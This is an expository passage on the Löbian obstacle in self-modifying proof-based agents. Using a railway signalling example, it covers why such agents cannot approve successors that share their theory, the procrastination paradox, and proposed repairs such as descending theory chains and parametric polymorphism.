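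1. According to the new version's code, it takes an action c only after it has checked a proof of C(c) in T.
2. So if I install it, every later action c will have a proof of C(c) behind it.
3. Installing it is an internal change, and step 2 is all that the rule requires of an internal change.
4. So installing it meets the criterion.

In the earlier two-register example, the Löbian obstacle arose because the parent had to trust the successor's proofs. Here the parent only has to show that the proofs exist. The new version can use the same argument to approve its own successor, and so on for any number of generations.

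People who believe that T is sound can complete the argument themselves. If everything T proves is true, every outside action by every generation achieves G. The program can't draw this conclusion, so its designers may be confident that an upgrade is safe even when the program can't prove it but is allowed to install the upgrade.

This permission is also very broad, because the part of the rule for internal changes doesn't mention G. A change that makes the program a million times slower meets the criterion as long as the slow version still checks its proofs. So does replacing the program with one that never acts, because there would be no later actions to check. The program would need another way to tell which permitted changes are worth making.

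Safety now depends on labelling actions correctly. If the program counted every action as internal, the rule would permit anything at all. To see why, let Φ be the statement that every action meets the criterion:

1. Suppose T proves Φ. Then T also proves C(c) for each particular action c.
2. This is all the rule requires of an internal change, so every action meets the criterion and Φ is true.
3. T can reproduce this reasoning, so it proves □Φ → Φ.
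4. By Löb's theorem, T proves Φ.

The program could then turn every signal green. Even one wrong label can be dangerous. Suppose the signals take their settings from an address in the computer's memory. Writing to this address moves trains, though it looks like an internal change. If the program labels the action internal, it doesn't have to prove anything about the trains before writing there. If it gives the action both labels, both halves of the rule apply, which is safe here. But if it also gives both labels to installing a new version, it has to prove that the installation achieves G, and the obstacle returns.

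The split rule also treats equivalent plans differently. The program P from the railway example could install its replacement, Q, over its own file or on a second computer, with the same effect on the trains. Under the split rule, P can overwrite its file because this is an internal change. Setting up the second computer is an outside action, so P would need a proof that the action achieves G, and for that it would have to trust Q's proofs. An agent with this rule could rewrite itself any number of times but could not build a separate machine that runs the same program.

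### A problem with the boundary built in

*Working through a small tiling result*, a 2025 post, gets a similar result in a toy problem. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose source code it can read, as its successor. It should accept the chocolate, and so should every program in any chain of successors. The chocolate question stands for an outside action and the successor question for an internal change, but the program never has to decide which kind of question it faces.

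A program is *good* if every finite chain of accepted successors that starts with it consists of programs that take the chocolate. Suppose our program accepts a successor Y if T proves that Y is good. If T is sound, we can see from outside T that our program is good, but T can't prove it. The proof would require T to prove "if T proves that Y is good, then Y is good" for every Y, including one that refuses chocolate. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that the refusing program is good, which is false.

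The post changes the definition so that a program is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that T *proves* to be good in this same sense. When our program considers itself as a successor, it has to show that whenever T proves Y good, T proves Y good. This is trivially true, so it accepts itself. It also accepts the original version and every successor the original would have accepted.

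In the discussion under the post, a reader worried that a self-referential definition might have many solutions, so that agents with different solutions would reject each other. The reader then withdrew the objection because, by Löb's theorem, all the solutions are provably equivalent.

The program still doesn't trust its own theory, T. Suppose a successor accepts Y when it has a proof that T proves Y good. Anyone who trusts T should accept this successor. But to accept it, the program would have to prove "if T proves that T proves Y good, then T proves Y good". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that it can prove every Y good, even one that refuses chocolate. The post calls its method brittle because it works only when an extra layer of proof fits just before a successor's own search for proofs. The method therefore works for exact copies and some variants, but not for every successor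 that has an equally good reason for its decisions.

### Trusting an outside machine that runs the same prover

The naturalistic principle also applies to beliefs. An accountant who relies on her calculator has no reason to distrust an identical one on a colleague's desk. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff hold that if an agent believes an outside machine implements the same prover it uses itself, the machine's results should persuade it as much as its own. They call this *naturalistic trust*. The agent can trust the outside machine without thinking it infallible, just as it trusts its own hardware, which can also fail.

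An ordinary proof-based agent doesn't have this trust. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine M that may take a certain action once it has verified a statement A. M builds an assistant, M′, to search for proofs in the same theory T, and M′ reports that it has proved A. If M had proved A itself, it could act immediately. But from the report M can conclude only that A is provable, and it can't infer A from that. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows what the result will be.

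The extra work may be tolerable, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it. At a million lines per second, M could check a trillion-line proof in less than 12 days. But if M′ has deleted the proof, M can't act on M′'s report. M may not even be able to act on its own knowledge. Weaver points out that there may be a short proof that A is provable even if the proof of A itself is astronomically long. M would then know that A is provable but never finish proving it.

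M could also connect M′ directly to its own list of theorems and call M′ part of its prover. M would then act on A as soon as M′ derived it. M′ would be as reliable as before, and the only difference would be that M now treated it as internal, as with the signalling program's new processor.

Weaver considers a less arbitrary fix, in which M would also accept □A as grounds for acting whenever it would accept A. M would then treat a report from M′ the same way as a proof of its own. This solves the two problems described so far, but not some closely related ones.

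Suppose a damaged log lets M prove that either the barrier is locked, which keeps section 4 clear, or M′ has proved that section 4 will stay clear. If A is the statement that section 4 will stay clear, M has proved

A ∨ □A

where ∨ means "or". Both possibilities would justify sending a train, but M can't tell which one holds. It has proved neither A nor □A, so it has no licence. Allowing longer chains, such as □□A, doesn't help either.

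A licence may also depend on infinitely many cases. Suppose M can act only if a timetable keeps the trains apart on every future day. M might prove that, for each day n, it could prove the timetable safe on day n. It still can't conclude that the timetable is safe on every day. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some theory would allow this step, and Weaver shows that no consistent theory of the relevant kind does:

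1. Let A(n) be the statement that n doesn't encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T.
2. If n doesn't encode such a proof, T can verify this with a finite calculation, so T proves A(n).
3. If n does encode such a proof, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n).
4. T can reproduce this argument, so it proves that A(n) is provable for every n.
5. If T could go from there to "A(n) is true for every n", it would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can do that.

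M also can't ignore every mention of provability when it looks for a licence. For example, Peano Arithmetic proves that if it proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent. If M ignores the reference to provability, this becomes "if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, it is inconsistent", which is equivalent to "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent".

So M can get the accountant's trust in the simplest case by changing what counts as a licence, but this doesn't give it a general way to use what it knows about its own proofs.

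### What marks off the self

Any split rule needs a test for what belongs to the agent. If the agent can rewrite itself completely, it can rewrite this test too. Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that whenever a system modifies itself, some part of it must stay fixed, at least during the change. Perrier calls this part the *supplement*, a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. In the Gödel machine, the supplement is in the background it uses to prove that a rewrite is beneficial. In systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it is in the benchmarks they use to test new versions of themselves.

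Perrier represents an update as an operation U and the test of identity as an operation Π that keeps the states that pass and discards the rest. The update preserves the identity if the order of the two operations doesn't matter:

[U, Π] = UΠ − ΠU = 0

For example, suppose a program counts as the signalling program if its file is signed with key K. If an update speeds up the search but keeps the key, the test gives the same result before and after the update. If the update replaces K with a new key, the old file passes the test but the new file fails it, so the result depends on whether the test comes before or after the update, and the test no longer identifies the same program.

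The same may happen to the program's description of itself. Let D be the operation that the system uses to tell its features apart, and R its self-description. Perrier proves that if R is built from D and parts that the update leaves alone, then [U, R] is a sum of terms that each contain [U, D]. In the simple case where R applies D twice, the formula is

[U, D²] = [U, D]D + D[U, D]

An update that disturbs D will therefore usually disturb R too, much as a new map changes the meaning of a hard-wired goal. Exceptions occur when the terms cancel. For example, if applying D twice restores the original state, no update disturbs D², but D² then gives the system no information about itself.

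The theorem applies to abstract operations, so we can't use it to estimate how often real updates would cause this problem. It doesn't rule out a fixed boundary, but it does suggest that designers can't protect an agent's identity test while leaving everything the test relies on open to change. Perrier concludes that if a system can modify the machinery that identifies it, its identity usually holds only relative to whatever an observer chooses to treat as fixed.

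An agent with a single criterion can approve a change without settling whether the resulting machine would still be the same agent, because it judges the change by what that machine would do. It still needs its present criterion while deciding, which fits Perrier's point that something must stay fixed during a change. But that criterion could be replaced afterwards, and barnacles show that a series of approved changes can gradually alter the goal.

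For ordinary software, people and institutions outside the program can keep the boundary in place. Perrier mentions source control, which records every version of the code, and cryptographic checks of which version is running. A split rule may therefore be enough for a program that never alters its hardware, can't add new machines and affects the world through only one channel. Its designers could count every change to its program files as internal and every command sent through that channel as external.

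Even then, the designers have to check that internal changes have no outside effects. Suppose the signalling program takes three seconds to restart after an update, and the signals keep their last settings during the restart. A train at 40 metres per second travels 120 metres in that time, perhaps past a signal that should have turned red. The designers would have to make the program turn the signals red before every restart, or treat the pause as an outside action that needs its own proof.

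## Testing whether an agent can approve its own design

A proof-based agent that judges every change by one rule needs the same kind of proof to install a new version of itself as to turn a signal green. An exact copy should be the easiest version to approve, so it serves as a minimum test. If the signalling program can't prove that a copy of itself would keep the trains apart, it is unlikely to prove this for a faster or cleverer version. Demski and Garrabrant describe a harder test, in which the successor is more intelligent than the agent that builds it.

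### Running the test on an exact copy

Suppose the signalling program, A₁, wants to start a copy, A₂, on a second computer and hand over the signals. Both programs reason in the theory T, and both take an action only if T contains a proof that it achieves the goal G, which is that no two trains are ever in the same section. To keep the argument short, suppose A₂ takes at most one action. A₁ then has to prove Built(A₂) → G, and it can try to do so like this:

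1. If A₁ builds A₂, then A₂ takes an action only if T contains a proof that the action achieves G. In symbols, Built(A₂) → ∀b (Do(b) → □(Do(b) → G)).
2. If T contains such a proof, the action really does achieve G. In symbols, ∀b (□(Do(b) → G) → (Do(b) → G)).
3. So if A₂ takes an action, G holds.
4. If A₂ takes no action, the signals stay red and G holds.
5. So if A₁ builds A₂, G holds.

As in the two-register example, only step 2 requires trust in the successor's proofs. It belongs to the soundness schema of T, the set of statements "if φ is provable in T, then φ". A₁ doesn't need the whole schema, only the statements about actions and the goal. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gives this requirement for a parent and a successor with different theories. In the notation used here, it is

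T₁ ⊢ ∀b (□_T₂(Do(b) → G) → (Do(b) → G))

The parent reasons in T₁, and the box refers to proofs in the successor's theory, T₂. If the successor is an exact copy of the parent, T₁ and T₂ are the same.

Fallenstein and Soares found the same requirement in the suggester-verifier. By studying the computer and the junction, the parent can establish that an action installs the new version and that the new default actions are good enough. But it must also know that whatever the new version's theory proves about its actions is true. Learning more about computers or railways can't establish this, because it depends only on the two theories.

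### Löb's theorem and its proof

Gödel's best-known sentence amounts to "T cannot prove this sentence". The logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence that amounts to "T can prove this sentence". As Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, recounts, Martin Löb answered with a general result about when a theory can vouch for its own proofs:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

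So T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only for statements φ that it can prove anyway. Henkin's sentence is equivalent to its own provability, so T proves that if the sentence is provable, it holds. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves the sentence.

The theorem depends on four conditions, which Ahrenbach lists. For all statements α and β:

- **Self-reference.** For every φ there is a sentence ψ such that T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). In arithmetic, the diagonal lemma provides ψ, which reads "if T proves this sentence, then φ".
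- **Necessitation.** If T ⊢ α, then T ⊢ □α. When T proves something, it also proves that it can.
- **Distribution.** T ⊢ □(α → β) → (□α → □β). From proofs of "if α then β" and of α, one can put together a proof of β.
- **Positive introspection.** T ⊢ □α → □□α. This is necessitation again, but as a statement that T itself proves.

Every line in the following proof is a theorem of T, given the assumption in step 1.

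| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □φ → φ | Assumption: T vouches for its own proofs of φ. |
| 2 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | Self-reference |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | T proves one half of step 2, so by necessitation it proves that it can. |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Distribution, from step 3. If T can prove ψ, it can prove what ψ amounts to. |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Distribution again, from step 4 |
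| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | Positive introspection |
| 7 | □ψ → □φ | Steps 5 and 6. If T can prove ψ, it can prove φ. |
| 8 | □ψ → φ | Steps 7 and 1. This is the only use of the assumption. |
| 9 | ψ | By step 2, ψ is equivalent to step 8. |
| 10 | □ψ | Necessitation, from step 9 |
| 11 | φ | Steps 8 and 10 |

The argument works for any φ, including a false one. Steps 2 to 7 hold in every theory that meets the four conditions, so such a theory can avoid proving a false φ only if step 1 fails for that φ. If φ is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

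### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose T did prove step 2 of A₁'s argument, the claim that whatever it proves about an action is true. Let b be the action of turning every signal green. T would then prove

□(Do(b) → G) → (Do(b) → G)

and by Löb's theorem it would also prove Do(b) → G. The same would be true of every other action A₂ could take, so every action would meet A₂'s criterion. A₁ could now approve A₂, but A₂'s check would no longer rule anything out. This is the *Löbian obstacle*: a proof-based agent can't use this argument to approve a successor with the same theory unless the theory is useless as a safeguard.

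The suggester-verifier leads to a contradiction. Its target statement is that an action is worth at least as much as the default action. Fallenstein and Soares point out that if T proved that every proof of such a statement is correct, it would also prove that the new fallback policy is the worst possible policy. If T could also prove that keeping the signals red is worth 0.4 and turning them all green is worth 0, it would prove that 0 is at least 0.4.

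Löb's theorem also determines how far A₁ can trust A₂. If A₁ has already proved that an action achieves G, it can prove "if T proves that this action achieves G, then it does", because the conclusion is a theorem. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this statement only for such actions. A₁ can therefore trust A₂'s answers only to questions it has already answered itself, but it wanted A₂ to answer new ones.

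For some goals, A₁ needs less than this kind of trust. Fallenstein shows that if the goal is that something never happens, and a computer could in principle calculate what the world does up to any given time, it is enough for the successor's theory to be consistent:

1. Suppose T proves that turning signal 7 green achieves G, but this is false. A₂ turns the signal green, and two trains end up in the same section at some time t.
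2. A finite calculation of everything up to time t would show this. T can reproduce any such calculation, so T proves that turning signal 7 green does not achieve G.
3. T has then proved a statement and its opposite, so it is inconsistent.
4. So if T is consistent, every proof of this kind is right.

A₁ could therefore replace step 2 with the single, much weaker assumption that T is consistent. But if T is consistent, T can't prove that it is. The obstacle remains even for an exact copy with a goal as simple as keeping trains apart.

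Löb's theorem rules out one argument for A₂, but A₁ may still find another. For example, A₁ may be able to prove that A₂ can't produce a bad result because A₂ checks every answer with a short calculation before acting. But if a successor relies on its proofs alone, a parent with the same theory has no alternative argument of this kind. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a proposed program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite useful. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it meets the same obstacle when it considers another Gödel machine with the same theory.

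The obstacle can arise even if the agent changes nothing, since keeping the same code is also a choice of successor. Weaver similarly argues that an agent that wants to know whether it will still reason correctly after a rewrite can't even confirm that it reasons correctly before the rewrite.

### Accepting every proof but not the policy of accepting proofs

Suppose A₂ sends A₁ a proof that turning signal 7 green is safe. A₁ checks the proof, finds no mistake and accepts the conclusion. It would do the same with any other valid proof in T. A₁ can predict this from its own code, which accepts the conclusion of any proof that passes the check. But it can't prove that all the conclusions it accepts this way are true.

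This seems odd because a person who would accept every proof in T would normally also say that T's proofs can be trusted. The reason is that having a proof is different from knowing that one exists. When A₂ sends a proof, A₁ has a particular list of statements, and each line gives it a reason to accept the conclusion. A₁ learns from □φ only that some number encodes a proof of φ. To move from □φ to φ in general, A₁ would have to rule out that some number encodes a proof of a false statement. If T is consistent, T can't rule this out, because it can't prove that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction.

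People who believe that T is sound are reasoning outside T. Their argument, written out in full, would require axioms that T lacks. For example, the usual axioms of set theory prove that Peano Arithmetic is sound, but if they are consistent, they can't prove their own soundness.

Weaver draws a similar distinction between trusting one result and trusting another agent to act. Being allowed to act on reports of particular proofs doesn't give a machine grounds to hand control to a successor, because to do that the machine would have to affirm every judgement the successor might ever make.

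### Dropping one principle at a time

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claimed in 2013 that the obstacle arises only when an agent has to satisfy the Vingean, tiling and naturalistic principles together. Under the Vingean principle, A₁ knows only that some proof will exist, without seeing the proof or knowing the action. The tiling principle means that this proof will be in A₁'s own theory. The naturalistic principle requires A₁ to show that building A₂ achieves G, just as it would for any other action. One can test the claim by dropping each principle in turn while keeping the other two.

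Without the Vingean principle, A₁ can wait until A₂ has found an action and then check the proof. Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle, because A₁ never has to reason about proofs it hasn't seen. Weaver suggests a design of this kind, in which the second agent may think but not act. He adds that for an agent that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may change. The obvious drawback is that checking takes time. Suppose A₂ finds a new signal setting every 2 seconds and A₁ needs 5 seconds to check each proof. After an hour, A₂ has sent 1,800 proofs, which take A₁ two and a half hours to check. A₁ also has to keep running forever, so it can never hand over control of the signals.

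Without the tiling principle, A₂ can use a weaker theory than A₁. Let T₁ contain everything in T₂, along with the soundness schema for T₂. A₁ can then prove step 2, since this requires only the soundness of T₂, not of T₁ itself. But A₂ can't prove everything A₁ could, and it has to give its own successor a still weaker theory. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the obstacle as a sequence of agents in which each can prove less than the one before.

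Without the naturalistic principle, the designers can split the criterion of action into one for internal actions and one for external actions. For an internal change, A₁ only has to show that the new version will act on proofs, so step 1 is enough. But safety then depends on correctly labelling every action as internal or external.

| Principle dropped | How A₁ avoids vouching for its own theory | Price |
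|---|---|---|
| Vingean | It checks each proof before anything happens. | The successor can act no faster than its parent can check. |
| Tiling | It vouches for a weaker theory. | Each generation can prove less than the one before. |
| Naturalistic | It shows only that the successor will act on proofs. | The agent needs a reliable boundary around itself and may approve useless changes to itself. |

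The claim is right that an agent can avoid the obstacle by giving up any one of the three principles, but "only" is too strong if it means that nothing else contributes. The obstacle also requires that the agent rely on proof and that its theory meet the four conditions for Löb's theorem. It appears with the first copy, because parent and successor share a theory. The number of generations mainly affects how much the agent loses by using weaker theories, and that loss may be acceptable if it will rewrite itself only twice.

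### The procrastination paradox

We could also get past the obstacle by giving A₁ the missing assumption as an axiom, so that it trusts its later self. Fallenstein and Soares show with a simple example how badly this can fail. An agent's only goal is to press a button at some time, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step.

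The agent considers what will happen if it does nothing now. At the next step, it will either press the button or have an argument that it can safely leave this until later. It trusts its later arguments, so it concludes that it will eventually press the button in either case, and it does nothing now. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button, although it is always convinced that it will. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*.

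They put the example into their suggester-verifier model as follows.

| Part of the model | In the example |
|---|---|
| Observations | Just one, ô, since every step looks the same |
| Actions | 1 (press the button) and 0 (do nothing) |
| Fallback policy | fallback(ô) = 1, so the default action is to press |
| Utility of pressing | EU(ô, 1) = 1 |
| Utility of doing nothing | EU(ô, 0) = EU(ô, π(ô)), where π(ô) is what the same agent does at the next step |

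The agent presses the button unless its suggester finds a proof that doing nothing is at least as good, or EU(ô, 0) ≥ EU(ô, 1). If T vouches for its own proofs, the suggester can find one:

1. According to the agent's code, π(ô) is either the default action, 1, or an action that T has proved to be at least as good as 1.
2. If T has proved this, it is true. This is the step that uses trust.
3. So EU(ô, π(ô)) ≥ EU(ô, 1) in either case.
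4. Doing nothing is worth EU(ô, π(ô)), so EU(ô, 0) ≥ EU(ô, 1).

The verifier accepts the proof and the agent does nothing. The definition of utility doesn't expose the mistake, because if the agent also does nothing at the next step, then π(ô) = 0 and the last row of the table becomes EU(ô, 0) = EU(ô, 0), which is true for any value of EU(ô, 0).

The argument in the example never uses a contradiction, although the agents' theory is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, any theory that proves that all its own proofs are sound is inconsistent and can prove anything. Designers can avoid the inconsistency by giving each agent in the sequence its own theory, but a version of the problem remains. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an infinite series of theories that extend Peano Arithmetic. If each theory proves the next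 one sound, all of them have only *nonstandard models*, which are number systems that satisfy the axioms but include extra numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Each of these theories must therefore have at least one axiom that is false for the ordinary natural numbers. Such a theory may be consistent and still prove that the agent presses the button at some step n, even though the agent never presses it. Fallenstein notes that the infinite series of theories in the 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff was consistent but unsound in this way.

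A reader commenting on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, traces the mistake to a recursion without a base case. Each agent passes the task to the next, but none of them has to carry it out. If the line of successors must end, the button does get pressed. Suppose the agent has only ten steps. At step 10 it has no later self to rely on, so it presses the button. At every earlier step it can safely wait because it will press at step 10.

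The reader therefore questioned whether the paradox needs solving at all. A designer could build in a counter that starts at 1,000 and falls by one with each delay, but this works only if the agent can tell which choices are delays. In the model, doing nothing leaves the agent with an exact copy of itself, so a counter that covered every such choice would also limit how many generations the agent could approve. An agent meant to approve copies indefinitely needs another way to avoid the paradox.

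Designers could also avoid the problem in this example by making pressing lose 10 per cent of its value with each step of waiting. Trusting its later self would then guarantee the agent only 0.9 for doing nothing, which is less than the 1 for pressing now, so it would press. But this changes the goal, and designers can't rely on every worthwhile task losing value at a steady rate.

### A test with two sides

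Now suppose the agent reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent. The agent can't prove in ZFC that everything ZFC proves is true, so step 2 fails and the suggester can't use this argument for doing nothing. The agent takes its default action and presses the button. The lack of trust that stops the agent from approving a harmless copy also stops it from putting off the task forever, so Fallenstein and Soares see the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox".

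They warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back, so designers have to test any repair in two situations.

| Design | Does it approve a harmless rewrite, such as an exact copy? | Does it press the button? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary theory, shared with the successor | No | Yes |
| Theory that fully trusts the successor | Yes | No |
| Acceptable repair | Yes | Yes |

Either half of the test is easy to pass alone. An agent that rejects every change to itself never puts off the button press by relying on a later self, and one that accepts every change approves all the harmless ones. Passing both is harder because waiting in the button example is a decision to run an exact copy. The agent has to approve a copy that takes over the signals but refuse to rely on one that would only put off the button press again.

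One difference between the two cases is how their goals can fail. If two trains ever share a section, they do so at a particular time, after a particular action, and someone could examine the proof for that action. The goal of pressing the button at some time can fail without failing at any particular time, since at every step the agent could still press it later. Fallenstein's argument from consistency therefore works for the railway but not for the button, because if T wrongly proves that the agent will press the button, no finite calculation will contradict it.

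Passing the test doesn't make a design good. An agent might approve exact copies of itself and press the button but reject every version that runs faster. Designers should therefore test the agent on a range of harmless rewrites, including improvements to the program that searches for proofs.

### Whether the difficulty depends on formal proof

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that the agents in the 2013 paper don't maximise utility and that "logical certainty is an illusion". An agent that relies on proof still has to assume a prior distribution over possible environments, so its conclusions about the world are never more certain than that assumption. This is a fair criticism of any agent that claims to have proved what the world will do, but it doesn't remove the obstacle. The agent in Fallenstein and Soares's model only has to prove comparisons of expected values, and it still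 can't confirm that its successor's proofs of them are correct.

Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is poorly suited to reasoning about the physical environment, but consider it natural for reasoning about source code. They also argue that the paradox depends on trust, whatever form the reasoning takes. It arises if the agent with the button trusts its later self enough to treat "I will have had a good reason" as grounds for waiting. Fallenstein had found almost the same failure in a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities to try to avoid the Löbian obstacle. This example shows that replacing proofs with probabilities isn't enough to remove the problem, though it doesn't show that every probabilistic agent will have it.

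Fallenstein and Soares also relate the problem to the halting problem, Russell's paradox, and the theorems of Gödel and Tarski, which all limit what a formal system can do when it reasons about itself. A system with too much power to reason about itself becomes inconsistent, and one with too little can't justify steps that are obviously right. They expect future agents to face some version of this difficulty but don't claim to know which.

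Ahrenbach extends the obstacle to the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which philosophers, economists and computer scientists use to model rational agents. He reads □ as "the agent knows" or "the agent believes" and checks whether the conditions for Löb's theorem still hold.

- In S5, the most common logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true. This axiom has the form □φ → φ, so if the agent can also form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem implies that it knows every statement, including false ones.
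- In KD45, a common logic of belief, an agent never believes a contradiction. Since the agent can derive this about itself, Löb's theorem implies that it believes one after all.

These results rely on Löb's theorem, which needs a kind of self-reference that the usual versions of these logics don't provide. Ahrenbach replies that researchers often add common knowledge, which is self-referential because it amounts to "φ is true, and everybody knows this sentence". This reply is weak because Löb's sentence puts its own provability after an "if" and the definition of common knowledge doesn't. Logicians can also add common knowledge to S5 without contradiction. Ahrenbach argues more convincingly that people can understand sentences like "If I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2", so a model of human-like reasoning should be able to express them.

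The argument is stronger for an agent that can rewrite itself. If the agent has its own source code and can do arithmetic, it can express "my program will come to believe φ" as a statement about a computation. The diagonal lemma then provides the kind of sentence Löb's theorem needs, whether or not the agent's designers intended this.

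## Repairs that keep formal proof

Designers of an agent that does arithmetic and has its own source code can't easily remove the self-reference behind Löb's theorem. They can still change which theory the successor uses, or ask the parent to prove something weaker about it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried both in 2013 and set four requirements for a good repair:

1. **Trust never falls below a base theory.** However many generations have passed, an agent can still rely on its successor's proofs in some fixed theory, such as Peano Arithmetic.
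2. **There is no gap between "each case" and "all cases".** An agent shouldn't accept a claim about 0, about 1, about 2 and so on, yet deny that it holds for every number.
3. **The agent can approve its own program**, and not only a variant of it.
4. **The agent has naturalistic trust.** Results from an outside machine that runs the agent's prover persuade it as much as its own results.

A stronger form of the second requirement would let an agent go from a proof that each case is provable to the conclusion that all cases hold. Weaver showed that no consistent theory of the relevant kind allows this step, so only the weaker form is useful for comparing repairs.

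### A chain of weaker theories

The simplest repair gives each successor a weaker theory than its parent's. In the version by Fallenstein and Soares, T₀ is the set theory ZFC. T₁ adds the soundness schema for T₀, T₂ adds the schema for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can prove that whatever T₆ proves is true, so it can approve a successor that uses T₆. That successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way.

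All these theories are consistent if there is a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*, an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sizes by the usual operations of set theory. Fallenstein and Soares note that people usually make this assumption to show that ZFC itself is consistent.

Starting at a higher level only delays the point at which the agent runs out of levels. An agent that starts at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and rewrites itself once a second runs out in less than 12 days. Starting above every finite level doesn't help either. An agent that uses T_ω, which combines every T_n, can approve a successor at any finite level, such as a trillion, but each later successor must use a lower level than the last. Logicians have extended the sequence far beyond T_ω, but every descending path through it is still finite.

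The chain passes the two-sided test, within its limits. According to a comment in the discussion of *Relating modal polymorphism to PA with soundness*, the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply when an agent builds a successor one level down, and a finite chain can't produce the procrastination paradox. If each agent that waits hands the button to an agent one level lower, the agent at T₀ has no successor to rely on and presses it.

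### An infinite descent

One could number the theories in the other direction, so that there is always a next one. Let W₀, W₁, W₂, … be theories that contain Peano Arithmetic, where each W_n also contains the soundness schema for W_{n+1}. This definition is circular, because each theory refers to a later one. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition.

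Unfortunately, the theories in this simple version are all inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore made the trust conditional. Let ψ(n) be the statement that the number n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. The extra axioms of W_n are now

ψ(n) → (□_{W_{n+1}}φ → φ)

for every φ. For any particular n, Peano Arithmetic can decode the number and check whether it is such a proof. If ZF is consistent, the check always succeeds, so W_n proves ψ(n) and trusts W_{n+1} completely. The agent can rewrite itself any number of times, and the theory never falls below Peano Arithmetic.

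The condition removes the inconsistency but leaves the agent with a false belief. Let χ be the statement that ZF is inconsistent, and let S be the statement that every W_n proves χ.

1. Suppose Peano Arithmetic proves S. Then each W_n proves that W_{n+1} proves χ.
2. W_n can now reason by cases. If ψ(n) is true, W_n trusts W_{n+1}, so χ is true.
3. If ψ(n) is false, then n encodes a contradiction in ZF, so χ is again true.
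4. So every W_n proves χ, which is what S claims. Peano Arithmetic can reproduce steps 1 to 3, so it proves "if S is provable, then S".
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves S.

Every agent in the sequence therefore believes that ZF is inconsistent, although it can prove for each particular number that the number doesn't encode a contradiction. The second requirement forbids this gap. The simple version fails because, without the condition ψ(n), the same argument works with a plain contradiction in place of χ.

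The false belief can do practical damage. Suppose the signalling program's goal is for a goods train to leave its siding eventually. The program could hand the signal to a routine that searches for a contradiction in ZF and lets the train go when it finds one. The program can prove that the search will succeed, so it approves the routine, and the train stays in the siding forever. The flaw is less serious for the goal of keeping trains apart, because the theories are consistent, and a consistent theory of this strength proves a claim of the form "this never happens" only if the claim is true.

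*Vingean reflection open problems* calls this construction "Marcello's Waterfall", after Herreshoff, and notes that it is subject to the procrastination paradox because the agent trusts its later self. A cleverer condition than ψ(n) wouldn't avoid false axioms, since the theorem Yudkowsky reports shows that they occur in any infinite series of theories that each prove the next one sound.

### Proving safety for κ steps

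Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other repair, *parametric polymorphism*, lets parent and successor use the same theory but weakens the statement that the parent has to prove. The theory, called P here, contains Peano Arithmetic and a name, κ, for a number that it doesn't specify. The agent takes an action only if P proves that the action keeps the trains apart for the next κ steps. In place of the soundness schema, P has the axioms

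κ > 0 → (□_P φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1))

In words, if P proves something about κ, then it is true of the number one smaller. The signalling program can now approve an exact copy of itself:

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. Otherwise, installing the copy takes one step, and the signals stay red during that step.
3. The copy then takes an action only if P proves that it keeps the trains apart for κ steps.
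4. By the new axioms, that action really keeps them apart for at least κ − 1 steps.
5. If the copy never acts, the signals stay red and the trains stay apart.
6. So installing the copy is safe for 1 + (κ − 1) = κ steps.

Löb's theorem doesn't stop this argument, because P has no axiom stating that what it proves about κ is true of κ itself. We can also check from outside that the axioms are true whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they are trivially true. If κ is 1, they mean that what P proves is true when κ is 0, which we have just established. The case of 2 follows from the case of 1, and so on. Whatever P proves about κ therefore holds for every number, so people looking at the design can conclude that the trains stay apart for any number of steps, but the agent can't, because it can't rule out that κ is 3.

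An agent with this design also presses the button. Its goal has to become "someone presses the button within κ steps". Since κ might be 0, the agent can't prove that it has time to wait, so it presses now.

But the agent also can't justify a useful delay. If it first has to walk to the button, it can't prove that it will arrive within κ steps, so it never sets out. Adding an axiom that κ is greater than 10 doesn't work, because the trust axioms would then let P prove that κ − 1 is greater than 10, so κ is greater than 11, and so on past every ordinary number. P would prove "κ is greater than n" for each n while also proving that κ is a number, which is again the gap between proving each case and proving that all cases hold.

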